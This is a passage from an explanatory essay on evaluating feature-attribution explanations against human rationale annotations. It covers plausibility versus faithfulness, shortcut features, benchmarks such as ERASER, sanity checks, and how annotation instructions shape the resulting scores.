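# Scoring AI explanations against human annotations that record human judgement, not the model's reasoning

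## What is compared when an explanation is scored against human annotations

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as a word, a sentence or a pixel, a number for its importance to that output. The method that computes these numbers is called an explainer. Researchers have proposed dozens of explainers over the past decade or so. Two explainers often give different numbers for the same output, so anyone relying on one needs a way to test it.

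A popular test compares an explanation with human annotations. Annotators mark the parts of an input that justify its correct answer, and the evaluator measures how well these match the parts to which the explainer assigns high importance. An agreement score is any number that measures this overlap. The score is hard to interpret because the annotators were justifying the correct answer, while the explainer is supposed to report why the model gave its answer.

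### One review and one classifier

Suppose a film review reads, "Another Larkfield film. The plot is thin, but the cast is wonderful and I left smiling." (Larkfield is an imaginary studio.) A sentiment classifier is a model that labels such a review positive or negative. The dataset pairs the review with the label that counts as correct, called the gold label, which here is positive. The classifier computes a probability for each label and outputs the more probable one, called the predicted label. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 and "negative" 0.20, the predicted label is positive, which matches the gold label.

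An explanation concerns one of those two scores, and the label for that score is called the explained class. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take the predicted label as the explained class and hold it fixed when they alter the input. If deleting a word changes the prediction from "positive" to "negative", they still track the score for "positive". An evaluator could explain the gold label instead, but the choice matters only on inputs where the model is wrong.

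One of the simplest explainers deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of "positive" falls. For four words of the review, with invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Word | Probability of "positive" without it | Importance | Marked by the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 0.74 | +0.06 | no |
| thin | 0.92 | −0.12 | no |
| wonderful | 0.51 | +0.29 | yes |
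| smiling | 0.66 | +0.14 | yes |

The importance of "thin" is negative because the classifier gives "positive" a higher probability without it. Importances that can be positive or negative are called signed. Their signs depend on which class is explained. Because the two probabilities add up to one, explaining "negative" instead would reverse every sign in the table. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explainers, describes an attribution as distributing "credit (or blame)" for a prediction among the input features.

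Other explainers calculate word scores differently. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one. SHAP averages the effect of adding a word over the possible subsets of the other words. Each method relies on an assumption that the model doesn't determine, such as what it means for a word to be absent, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no explainer is free of such assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. When two explainers rank different words as most important, an annotator's marks look like a way to choose between them.

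The last column of the table comes from a human annotator, who knows that the review is positive and marks "the cast is wonderful" and "I left smiling" as the evidence for that label. The marked words are the human rationale. Each word is either in the rationale or not, with no size or sign attached. To compare the attribution with it, many evaluators turn the attribution into a set too, by keeping only the few words with the highest importance. Here the top two are "wonderful" and "smiling", which are both in the rationale, so the explanation scores well.

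### What the model used, what the explainer reports, what the annotator marked

This section refers to three sets of features. H is the set that the human annotator marked. E is the set that the explainer reports as important. M is the set that the model relied on, meaning the parts of the input that its output depended on.

The agreement score compares E with H. The evaluator has both, which is much of the test's appeal. Comparing E with M would show whether the explainer did its job, which is to report the words that drove the output. Comparing M with H would show whether the classifier depended on the words a person would cite. That question is about the classifier itself, so it applies even if nobody has tried to explain the classifier's output.

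The standard names for two properties of an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate component, trained on justifications written by people, that writes a justification for each prediction. Its justifications will tend to convince, but they need not reflect what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings like a courtroom, where a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may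 be the worst possible outcome there.

In these terms, faithfulness is the relation between E and M. Plausibility is a relation between E and a human audience, and the agreement score stands in for it. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls agreement with human highlights a common "proxy for plausibility". The term fits because the annotator of the Larkfield review never sees the explanation, and nobody asks whether it is convincing. The evaluator assumes that people find an explanation convincing when it picks out the words they would have picked.

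### Why nobody can look up M

If M were available, evaluators would compare E with it directly and would not need H to test explainers. The owner of a neural network can print out every parameter, but the parameters come without labels. Developers don't choose them directly; they write the training procedure that produces them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Looking for the neuron for praise of actors and checking whether it was active is unlikely to work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, and that attention heads, another standard building block of language models, are no easier to interpret.

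Observing a model's inputs and outputs is also not enough to show which features it uses. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically on every test while one uses robust features and the other uses a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but that no person would accept as a reason for it. For example, the studio's name would be a shortcut if most Larkfield films in the training data had good reviews.

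Several explanations can fit a network equally well, even when the network is tiny and researchers have complete access to it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to enumerate every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found many different parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour without error, several valid interpretations of a single part, and two different algorithms that both passed the causal tests perfectly. This result matters more for the phrase "reasoning process" than for M as a set of input features, because any way of computing "exclusive or" has to use both inputs. The competing explanations therefore agree about which inputs matter but differ on the steps in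 between.

Which inputs matter is therefore the easier question, and one can test it by changing the input and watching the score, but the answer depends on the change. If deleting "wonderful" and "smiling" together lowers the classifier's probability of "positive" to 0.45, and deleting "Larkfield" as well lowers it to 0.10, then removing the studio's name from the stripped review lowers the probability by 0.35. Removing it from the full review lowered the probability by only 0.06, because the words of praise made up for its absence. Both figures are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat-map explanations, which give one number per word, rest on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently, and here they plainly do not.

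Shanklin and colleagues show that this is a general difficulty for measures of faithfulness. One measure deletes the reported words and checks whether the score falls, another keeps only those words and checks whether the score holds up, and a third checks whether the importances predict how the score changes under many perturbations of the input. Any two of these measures will, in some cases, rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They interpret faithfulness as a real requirement that leaves some choices open, which an evaluator has to justify for the use at hand. M is best read with this in mind, as shorthand for the parts of the input that the output depended on under a stated way of changing the input.

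Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply M by judging explanations directly, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand that reasoning and would not need the explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, likewise attribute the lack of a ground truth for explanations to missing knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. Evaluators use H instead of M.

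### How the annotations came to be a test

Human rationales were first collected to help train models. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to train a text classifier on fewer labelled examples. Annotators have to find reasons for a label anyway, so the researchers asked them to record those reasons too. They used 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative. The guidelines asked annotators to highlight "words and phrases that would tell someone to see the movie" in a positive review, and those that would tell someone not to see it in a negative one. Annotators had to mark enough to make a convincing case, but did not have to mark everything. Under these instructions, an annotator would leave "The plot is thin" unmarked in the Larkfield review, although it bears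 on the verdict.

One of the three researchers marked 1,800 reviews in this way, always in support of the gold label, averaging between eight and nine phrases per review. The team then used the marks to train the classifier. They made a separate copy of the review for each marked phrase, with that phrase removed, and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. This raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% at the largest training size.

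In this procedure, the marks were hints about what a classifier should use, not a description of how one worked. Such hints are useful only if the classifier would not have learned the same thing without them. Zaidan and colleagues remark that rationales "need not correspond to machine learning features", and theirs did not. Their classifier registered only which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks occurred in a review, so it treated "don't go see this movie", a sample rationale from the guidelines, as separate words in no order.

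By the end of the 2010s, many groups were building text models that came with explanations, but each group used its own datasets and measures, so the results were hard to compare. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *ERASER* to fix this. The benchmark puts seven existing datasets into one format, all with human rationales, which it defines as "snippets that support outputs". The same film reviews are among them. Other tasks include checking a claim against source texts and working out from a clinical trial report whether a treatment had an effect. Models are scored on their predictions, on how well their explanations agree with the human rationales, and, separately, on faithfulness.

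DeYoung and colleagues made that separation deliberately. They write that comparisons with human rationales assess plausibility but "do not establish whether the model actually relied on these particular rationales". They also decline to favour any one measure when ranking the entries. *QUACKIE* (2020), another benchmark, goes further and calls evaluation against human-annotated ground truth biased towards plausibility by construction.

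The practice spread well beyond text. The online catalogue of evaluation measures from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists more than sixty works that score explanations on human-annotated data. In many of the image datasets, the annotations are boxes or outlines that people drew around objects for another purpose. Evaluators reused these drawings as a stand-in for human reasons, although the annotators never gave any.

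### What people take a high score to mean

Researchers draw different conclusions from a high agreement score, often without saying which one they intend.

The most modest reading of the score is that the explanation looks reasonable to people. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) uses it this way, counting an explanation as plausible to the degree that it agrees with human rationales, such as "great movie" for a positive review. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) applies the same idea to language models that explain their own answers by picking out words from the input. It also aims at plausibility, but its wording is stronger, since it takes human rationales as "the ground truth for explaining a decision".

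If human annotations were literally a ground truth for the model's decision, matching them would support a stronger conclusion, that the explainer is accurate. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) describes the strategy of treating human rationales as a gold standard and grading the machine's rationales against them. The intuition it gives is that the labels in these tasks come from people, so people's reasons for the labels seem authoritative too. On this view, an explainer that matches the human annotation H has found the right words.

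Others assume the explainer is accurate and conclude that the model reasons as people do. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) computes attributions with Integrated Gradients and SHAP and scores them against human marks to measure "whether model evidence aligns with human rationales". In explanation-guided learning, developers train for this alignment by adding a term to the objective that penalises the model when its attributions differ from the human rationale. They hope the model will then be "right for the right reasons". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ask whether this training changes what models rely on or only makes their explanations look better.

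For the Larkfield review, the modest conclusion is that "wonderful" and "smiling" are sensible words to highlight. The conclusion about the explainer is that these words contributed more to the 0.80 than the studio's name did. The conclusion about the model is that it judged the film by its cast and the reviewer's mood, as a person would. The last two conclusions are about M, but the score was computed only from E and H.

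## Why a human rationale is not a record of the model's reasoning

The annotator of the 2007 film reviews marked phrases years before most of the classifiers tested against them existed. The marks stay the same when an engineer retrains a classifier and it comes to depend on different words. Suppose two classifiers both call a review positive, one because of the praise and the other because of the studio's name. An evaluator will compare both explanations with the same marked phrases, so a faithful explanation of the second classifier will look wrong.

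Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a medical example of the problem. A network learns to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. Far more of the centre's patients have cancer, and the centre prints a timestamp in the top-left corner of its images, so the network can do well by detecting the timestamp. A radiologist marking the evidence for cancer on the same images would mark tissue. The network and the radiologist often give the same answer for unrelated reasons. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement with human judgement can support a claim that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

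### What can cause a low score

Suppose an explainer reports the two words with the highest importance, and the agreement score is the share of those words that the annotator marked. On the Larkfield review, the score is 0.5.

One possible cause of a low score is a bad explainer. Suppose the classifier relied on "wonderful" and "smiling" and the annotator marked both, but the explainer reported "wonderful" and "film". Another possible cause is a classifier that doesn't reason as people do. It may have relied on "wonderful" and "Larkfield", the studio's name, and the explainer correctly reported both, but no annotator would mark the studio's name. The annotation may also be incomplete. The classifier may have relied on "wonderful" and "smiling", and the explainer reported both, but the annotator marked only "wonderful" because one word was enough to make the case.

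The score is 0.5 each time, but depending on the case, the remedy is a better explainer, a retrained classifier, or new annotations. Reading the explanations helps a little. An evaluator who sees "smiling" counted as an error will suspect that the annotations are wrong. But an evaluator who sees "Larkfield" or "film" reported as important can't tell whether the explainer made a mistake or correctly reported a shortcut the classifier uses.

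Incomplete marks are common, partly because projects give annotators different instructions. Sen, Samory and colleagues observe in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations* that some projects ask for every word that supports the label and others only for enough words to justify it. Yet anyone who uses the marks as ground truth assumes that they contain "all and only the patterns relevant for a task". In one of the paper's examples, a classifier should label the sentence "women are terrible drivers" sexist. An annotator might mark only "terrible", although the sentence is sexist because it generalises about women. If the classifier has learned to detect the generalisation, a faithful explanation will include "women" and lose points for it.

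Annotators cannot mark patterns that nobody, including experts, has noticed. Sen and colleagues point out that people also use machine learning to discover patterns, and that models outperform human experts in some fields. They expect lower overlap with human annotations for a classifier of moral values than for a classifier of sentiment, because moral values are harder to tie to particular words. The score may therefore drop from one task to another for reasons unrelated to the explainer.

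### What can cause a high score

Suppose the marks are complete. For any single prediction, the explanation is either faithful or unfaithful, and the model relied either on the words that people marked or on others.

| Explanation | What the model relied on | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The marked words | High |
| Faithful | Other words | Low |
| Unfaithful | The marked words | Low, because the explainer reports something else |
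| Unfaithful | Other words | High if the explainer happens to report the marked words, otherwise low |

A high score can therefore mean that the explanation is faithful, or that the model used a shortcut and the explainer missed it. In the notation of the previous section, a perfect score means that the explainer's set E equals the human's set H. The explanation is then faithful exactly when H also equals M, the set that the model relied on. The score doesn't show whether the model used the evidence a person would use.

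This distinction matters most when people use explanations to look for shortcuts. In the usual procedure for medical diagnosis, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, developers train a model, compute attributions and inspect them for signs that the model relies on something like the timestamp. Suppose the developers first choose an explainer by its agreement with radiologists' marks. If the model does use the timestamp, an explainer that highlights the timestamp will score badly and one that highlights the lungs regardless will score well, so the developers will choose an explainer that hides the fault they are looking for.

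Zhou and colleagues built datasets in which they knew what the model relied on. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then altered every image assigned one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network that predicts these labels accurately must be using the alteration. Of 100 networks trained this way, each on a random pair of species and a random type of alteration, 70 passed 95% accuracy on new images. An accurate explainer should have placed nearly all the importance inside the altered region, but none of those tested did so consistently. The best, SHAP, placed an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image.

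Nobody asked annotators to mark evidence in these altered photographs. If annotators had outlined the birds, as they do in many image datasets, an explainer would have agreed more closely with them by highlighting the bird, even though the dataset was built so that the bird had nothing to do with the label.

### An example in which agreement ranks the explainers wrongly

Evaluators mostly use agreement scores to rank explainers. If every explainer's score were too low by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct. But the scores can also produce a wrong ranking, as the following invented example shows.

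In a hypothetical dataset, people have marked two sentiment words in each review. On 70% of the reviews, a classifier relies on exactly those two words. On the other 30%, it relies on a shortcut, such as the studio's name, and the marked words make no difference to its output. A perfectly faithful explainer reports whatever the classifier relied on. Scored against the marked words, it gets 1 on the 70% and 0 on the 30%, which averages 0.70.

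The competing "explainer" is a list of sentiment words compiled in advance. It returns the words in the review that are on the list and never uses the classifier. If the list contains all the words the annotators marked and no others from these reviews, it scores 1.00. An evaluator who trusts agreement with the annotations will prefer the word list, even though it gives the same explanation for every classifier.

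For a more realistic comparison, suppose the explainer is noisy. On 80% of each kind of review, it reports the words the model used. On 10% of the shortcut reviews, it instead reports the words the annotators marked. In its remaining errors, it reports irrelevant words.

| Explainer | Agreement with the marks | Match with what the classifier relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Noisy | 0.59 | 0.80 |
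| Word list | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Agreement correctly places the faithful explainer above the noisy one, but it places the word list above both, when it should come last.

A little algebra shows when the ranking can be trusted. Let *a* be the share of ordinary reviews on which an explainer reports the marked words, and *b* the share of shortcut reviews on which it does the same. Its agreement score is 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*. On the ordinary reviews the marked words are the right answer, so a higher *a* is a real merit. On the shortcut reviews they are the wrong answer, and the score rewards the explainer for giving it. The faithful explainer has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it ranks above a rival only if

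0.7(1 − *a*) > 0.3*b*.

The left side is what the rival loses by missing the marked words when the classifier used them, and the right side is what it gains by reporting those words when the classifier didn't use them. For the noisy explainer, the loss is 0.14 and the gain is 0.03, so the ranking is right. For the word list, the loss is 0 and the gain is 0.30, so the ranking is wrong.

If the classifier relied on the marked words in every review, the term with *b* would disappear and agreement would measure faithfulness directly. Agreement also ranks two imperfect explainers correctly if they behave alike on the shortcut reviews and differ only on the ordinary ones. But an evaluator can't check either condition without separate tests of what the classifier relied on in each review.

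The score can also change while the explainer stays the same. If a better classifier relied on the marked words in 90% of the reviews, the faithful explainer would score 0.90. *QUACKIE* notes that when a benchmark supplies annotations but no model to explain, progress in classification can look like progress in explanation. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, use this dependence by holding the explainer fixed and comparing how agreement varies with the model and the dataset.

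### The first "logic trap" and a concession

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews the common ways of testing explainers and identifies a faulty inference, or "logic trap", in each. The first trap is to assume that a neural network solves a problem the way people do.

Their example comes from earlier work that compared three explainers on a phrase from a restaurant review, "used to be my favorite". One of them, contextual decomposition, gave "favorite" a positive importance and "used to be" a negative one. Its developers argued that it was better because only its result matched how people understand the phrase. But a classifier could easily misread this phrase. If the classifier being explained ignored "used to be", an explanation that gave those words a negative importance was inaccurate, however sensible it looked.

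Ju and colleagues argue that deep models often rely on correlations no person would accept, even when their answers are right. Importance scores that look absurd may therefore be accurate, so a mismatch with human annotations can't show that an explainer is wrong. They conclude that human annotations should never be used as ground truth for scoring explainers. As evidence, they cite a question-answering model of their own that gave mostly the same answers after they blanked out the questions.

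The conclusion depends on how often models behave like this. On a task where a model nearly always used the marked words, the marks would approximate M well, and scoring against them would do little harm. One model's results on one dataset show that the problem is real but not how large it is for another model, so an evaluator has to find that out before scoring against the marks. Jacovi and Goldberg advise, without exception, against using human-provided gold labels in tests of faithfulness, because the labels introduce people's expectations of what the model *should* do.

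Many explainers work without any human annotation. They delete words or compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the input. If the result still resembles what people marked, Ju and colleagues concede that the resemblance can be seen as coming from the model's reasoning. This is a fair argument, because the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. It would also answer the word-list example, since whoever compiled the list put human knowledge of sentiment into it, and nobody does that with a gradient.

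### Other places a match can come from

An explainer's output depends on the model, the input and the explainer's own fixed procedure. People tend to mark the parts of an input that stand out. If the procedure gives those parts high importance regardless of the model, its explanations will resemble human marks without revealing anything about the model.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that this happens with some widely used explainers for images. They computed the explanation of a trained network's output, replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and computed the explanation again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so an explanation of what the trained network learned should have changed a great deal. The explanations from plain gradients and GradCAM did,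 but those from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, did not change. The output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network, also looked very similar to the explanations from some of the explainers.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The signs therefore depended on what the network had learned, while much of the visible shape came from the image. An annotator's outline has no signs, so a comparison that ignores sign would mostly pick up the shape.

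The formula for a simpler explainer shows how the image gets in. "Gradient times input" gives pixel *i* the importance

*x*ᵢ × ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the pixel's value and *S* is the score of the explained class. In the standard dataset of handwritten digits, background pixels have the value zero, so their importance is zero for every possible network. All the importance has to fall on the strokes of the digit, which is also what a person would mark. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and a reference input, so with a black reference image it has the same property.

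Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations with each other, not with human annotations, so their experiments don't show how much an explainer can agree with human annotations without using the model. The pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), gives a figure for this. The explainer picks the most important point in a photograph for a given category, such as "dog", and succeeds if the point lies on an object of that category, according to boxes or outlines drawn by people. One baseline always picks the centre of the photograph, without using the model or the photograph's content.

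*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that, for one network on a standard set of photographs, the centre rule succeeds 69.6% of the time. The explainer from the 2016 paper, excitation backprop, reaches 77.1%, and a later one, extremal perturbation, reaches 88.0%. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and that alone accounts for most of excitation backprop's score. On the images classed as difficult, the centre rule drops to 42.4%, excitation backprop to 56.6% and extremal perturbation to 77.3%. The explainers' lead over the centre rule roughly doubles on these images, so they are picking up something besides the photographers' habits. It is still unclear whether that comes from the network or from other properties of the image, such as edges.

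These figures allow a test of the concession. Suppose an evaluator thinks an explainer is equally likely to track the model or ignore it, and that the model relies on the marked features in half of the inputs. An explainer that tracks the model will then match the marks on a randomly chosen input with probability 0.5. If an explainer that ignores the model would match them only 5% of the time, a match raises the probability that the explainer tracks the model from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. If an explainer that ignores the model would match them 70% of the time, as the centre rule does, a match counts against the explainer, because it lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7), or about 0.42.

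Agreement with human annotations can be evidence about the model when it is hard to achieve without using the model. Evaluators can check this by scoring a rule that ignores the model, and by scoring the same explainer on a network with random weights. An explainer's score suggests that its explanations depend on what the model learned only if it is higher than both of these.

An explanation can depend on the model's behaviour without reflecting its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its highlights would overlap with human annotations more often on correct answers than on wrong ones, even though they have no connection with what the model used to reach its answer.

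*Where Not to Learn* (2026) trains image classifiers so that their attributions fall on the objects people have outlined, and measures success with the pointing game. Scores also improved under explainers not used in training, so the gains were not specific to one explainer. The paper nevertheless states that agreement between attributions and outlines doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the object.

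### Language models that explain themselves

Ju and colleagues' concession applies to explainers that work without human annotations. It may not apply to self-explanations, in which a language model lists the words that justify its own answer. A language model has learned from reasons that people wrote, like the justification-writing component that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, so it could list the words a person would cite whether or not those words determined its answer.

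*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares models' self-explanations with human rationales and with computed attributions. The latest version, retitled *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, uses three tasks: judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, detecting signs of forced labour in news articles, and checking claims about climate change against evidence. The models come from four open-weight families, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. The study computes the attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the model's output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each input word has a share.

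The study used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between self-explanations and human annotations. Kappa is 1 when the selections are identical and 0 when they overlap only as much as expected by chance.

| Task | Kappa between self-explanations and human marks |
|---|---|
| Sentiment (English) | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labour | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The models picked many of the words that people had marked for sentiment, but the overlap on climate claims was not much better than chance.

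Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness, and included the human marks as if they were an explanation of the model. In their results, which are curves rather than single figures, the self-explanations were at least as faithful as the human marks, and LRP was less faithful.

An evaluator who ranked explanations by agreement would put the human marks first, because they agree perfectly with themselves, and far ahead of the self-explanations, which had a kappa of 0.2. But the faithfulness curves showed no advantage for the human marks over the self-explanations. Low agreement on the climate claims is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the self-explanations there.

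The comparison between self-explanations and LRP is incomplete because the latest version gives no kappa between LRP and the human marks. If LRP agreed less with people than the self-explanations did, agreement would have ranked the two correctly. The faithfulness ranking is also open to dispute, since Shanklin and colleagues showed that measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations is better.

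*Mind the Gap* reports seemingly less favourable results for self-explanations. It tested models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The self-explanations largely correlated with human judgement, but the reasoning they suggested differed from the models' actual reasoning. The two studies are compatible, because self-explanations can be at least as faithful as human annotations without being very faithful.

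## Preparing the annotations and choosing a measure

An evaluator can deal with some of these problems before running any explainer. Incomplete marks lower the score of a faithful explanation, but the evaluator can estimate how incomplete they are. The evaluator can also compute how well a rule that ignores the model matches people's marks. The work starts with the annotators' instructions, which many datasets don't publish.

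### What annotators had to mark

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, looked up how annotators had marked the texts in the seven datasets of the ERASER benchmark. For three datasets, including the film reviews, they found out who the annotators were and what they earned, but found no detailed instructions. For the other four, they found instructions but nothing about the annotators' qualifications. Where the instructions are missing, reading a few dozen marked texts usually shows whether annotators picked out single words or whole sentences, and whether they stopped once they had marked enough to justify the label.

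Some annotation instructions restrict in advance what can count as a correct explanation. In e-SNLI, one of the ERASER datasets, the task is to say whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. DeYoung and colleagues report that when the answer was "neither", annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence. A classifier that compares the two sentences relies on both, so a faithful explanation of its answer will include words that no annotator was allowed to mark.

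In their paper on *ferret*, a software toolkit for comparing explainers, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) point out that HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, has marks only on posts that annotators found hateful or offensive. The evaluator has to leave out the normal posts, because the lack of marks there doesn't mean that no word mattered.

Anyone scoring explanations also needs to establish whether annotators marked all the evidence or only enough to support the label. For some of their data, DeYoung and colleagues hired new annotators to mark all the evidence, which shows how much the original marks had left out. The share of text marked rose from 7.45% to 19.10% in the film reviews and from 1.38% to 4.47% in the reports of clinical trials.

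If the original film-review marks are a subset of the exhaustive ones, they contain about 39% of the evidence. Suppose a classifier relied on all the evidence and an explainer reported exactly that. Scoring the explainer against the original marks would count 61% of the words it reported as false alarms. This estimate is rough, because the two percentages behind it come from different numbers of reviews, but an error of this size could easily hide the difference between a good explainer and a mediocre one.

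Annotating the texts again can be cheap. The new annotators took about five minutes per film review at $8.50 an hour, or roughly 70 cents each. The trial reports needed medical professionals, who took 31 minutes per document, at a cost of about $13.

Mixing the two kinds of marks also causes problems. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, trained one model on human marks for the film reviews and tested it against the exhaustive marks. It scored 0.144 on a measure of how well whole phrases match, while a model trained without human marks scored 0.203. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to the test marks being more extensive than the training marks.

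Other marks were never meant as reasons. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, another set of film reviews, people rated the sentiment of individual phrases, and Attanasio and colleagues derive "rationales" from those ratings with a rule of thumb. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) uses object outlines as marks for photographs, and its examples show that an outline may include too little or too much. On a photograph of a train, all the explainers compared in the paper highlighted the tracks, probably because most training photographs of trains also show tracks. The outline covers only the train, so an explainer that correctly highlights the tracks loses points. On some animals, the paper's own explainer mostly highlighted the head. If the network recognises the animal by its head, the explainer still loses points for leaving out the rest of the body.

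Annotations that mark whole sentences, as in most of the ERASER datasets, also have the second problem. If three words of a marked twenty-word sentence determined the classifier's output, a faithful explanation would include only 15% of the marked words.

Sometimes the task leaves open which parts of the input are relevant. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a test from computer-generated scenes and questions such as "How many objects are left of the grey cube?" The relevant part could be the cube alone, the cube and the objects to be counted, or every object that some step of the question picks out. They prepared a separate set of marks for each reading. The same approach works for human annotations. If one explainer scores higher than another under every defensible version of the marks, the result doesn't depend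 on which version the evaluator chose.

### How the wording changes the marks

Chiang and Lee tested the effect of instructions directly. They had paid online workers mark 100 sentences from film reviews under seven sets of instructions, with three workers per sentence. They then scored five explainers of one classifier against each set of marks. The classifier was a version of BERT trained to recognise sentiment. BERT is a language model from 2018 that researchers still use in this kind of work.

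The table gives the average share of words that workers marked and the agreement scores (Cohen's kappa) of two explainers, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

| Instruction | Share of words marked | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the sentiment | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words critical for predicting it | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that support it | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
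| Parts critical for predicting it | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Parts that support it, with examples marking single words | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Parts that support it, with examples marking whole phrases | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The classifier, the sentences and the explanations were the same in every row. Workers marked more than twice as many words under the last instruction as under the one about removal, and which explainer scored higher depended on the wording. Integrated Gradients was ahead by 0.05 when workers imagined removing words and behind by 0.07 when they had seen examples of whole phrases. With 100 sentences, the smaller gaps may be noise, but the drop from 0.47 to 0.34 for a single explainer is harder to attribute to noise.

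Occlusion, the explainer that deletes each word in turn, scored 0.34 against those marks, well below Integrated Gradients, even though the instruction about removal resembles its method. Workers imagined how removal would change *their own* confidence, and the classifier's confidence evidently changed in other ways.

Workers also agreed with each other most under this instruction. Chiang and Lee had expected example annotations to raise agreement too, but the examples didn't. An evaluator who commissions new annotations should therefore define importance by a concrete test like removal, and expect the annotations to be sparse.

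The choice of workers matters as much as the wording. On a set of common-sense questions, about 17% of the annotations from workers with an approval rating above 80% were empty, although the instructions said the researchers would reject empty ones. Among workers with a rating above 95%, only 1.7% were empty, but some of these workers still marked only the first word of each text or picked words at random. Chiang and Lee eventually selected workers by hand after a trial of ten tasks.

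Most of the findings about agreement did not hold for the common-sense questions, where workers agreed more regardless of the instruction. The classifier for that task was right only 48.5% of the time, and Chiang and Lee suggest this may have kept the explainers from explaining it well.

### How far annotators agree with each other

If two careful people mark different words, no explainer can match both. Agreement between annotators therefore gives a reference level for the explainer's score. For kappa the formula is

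κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

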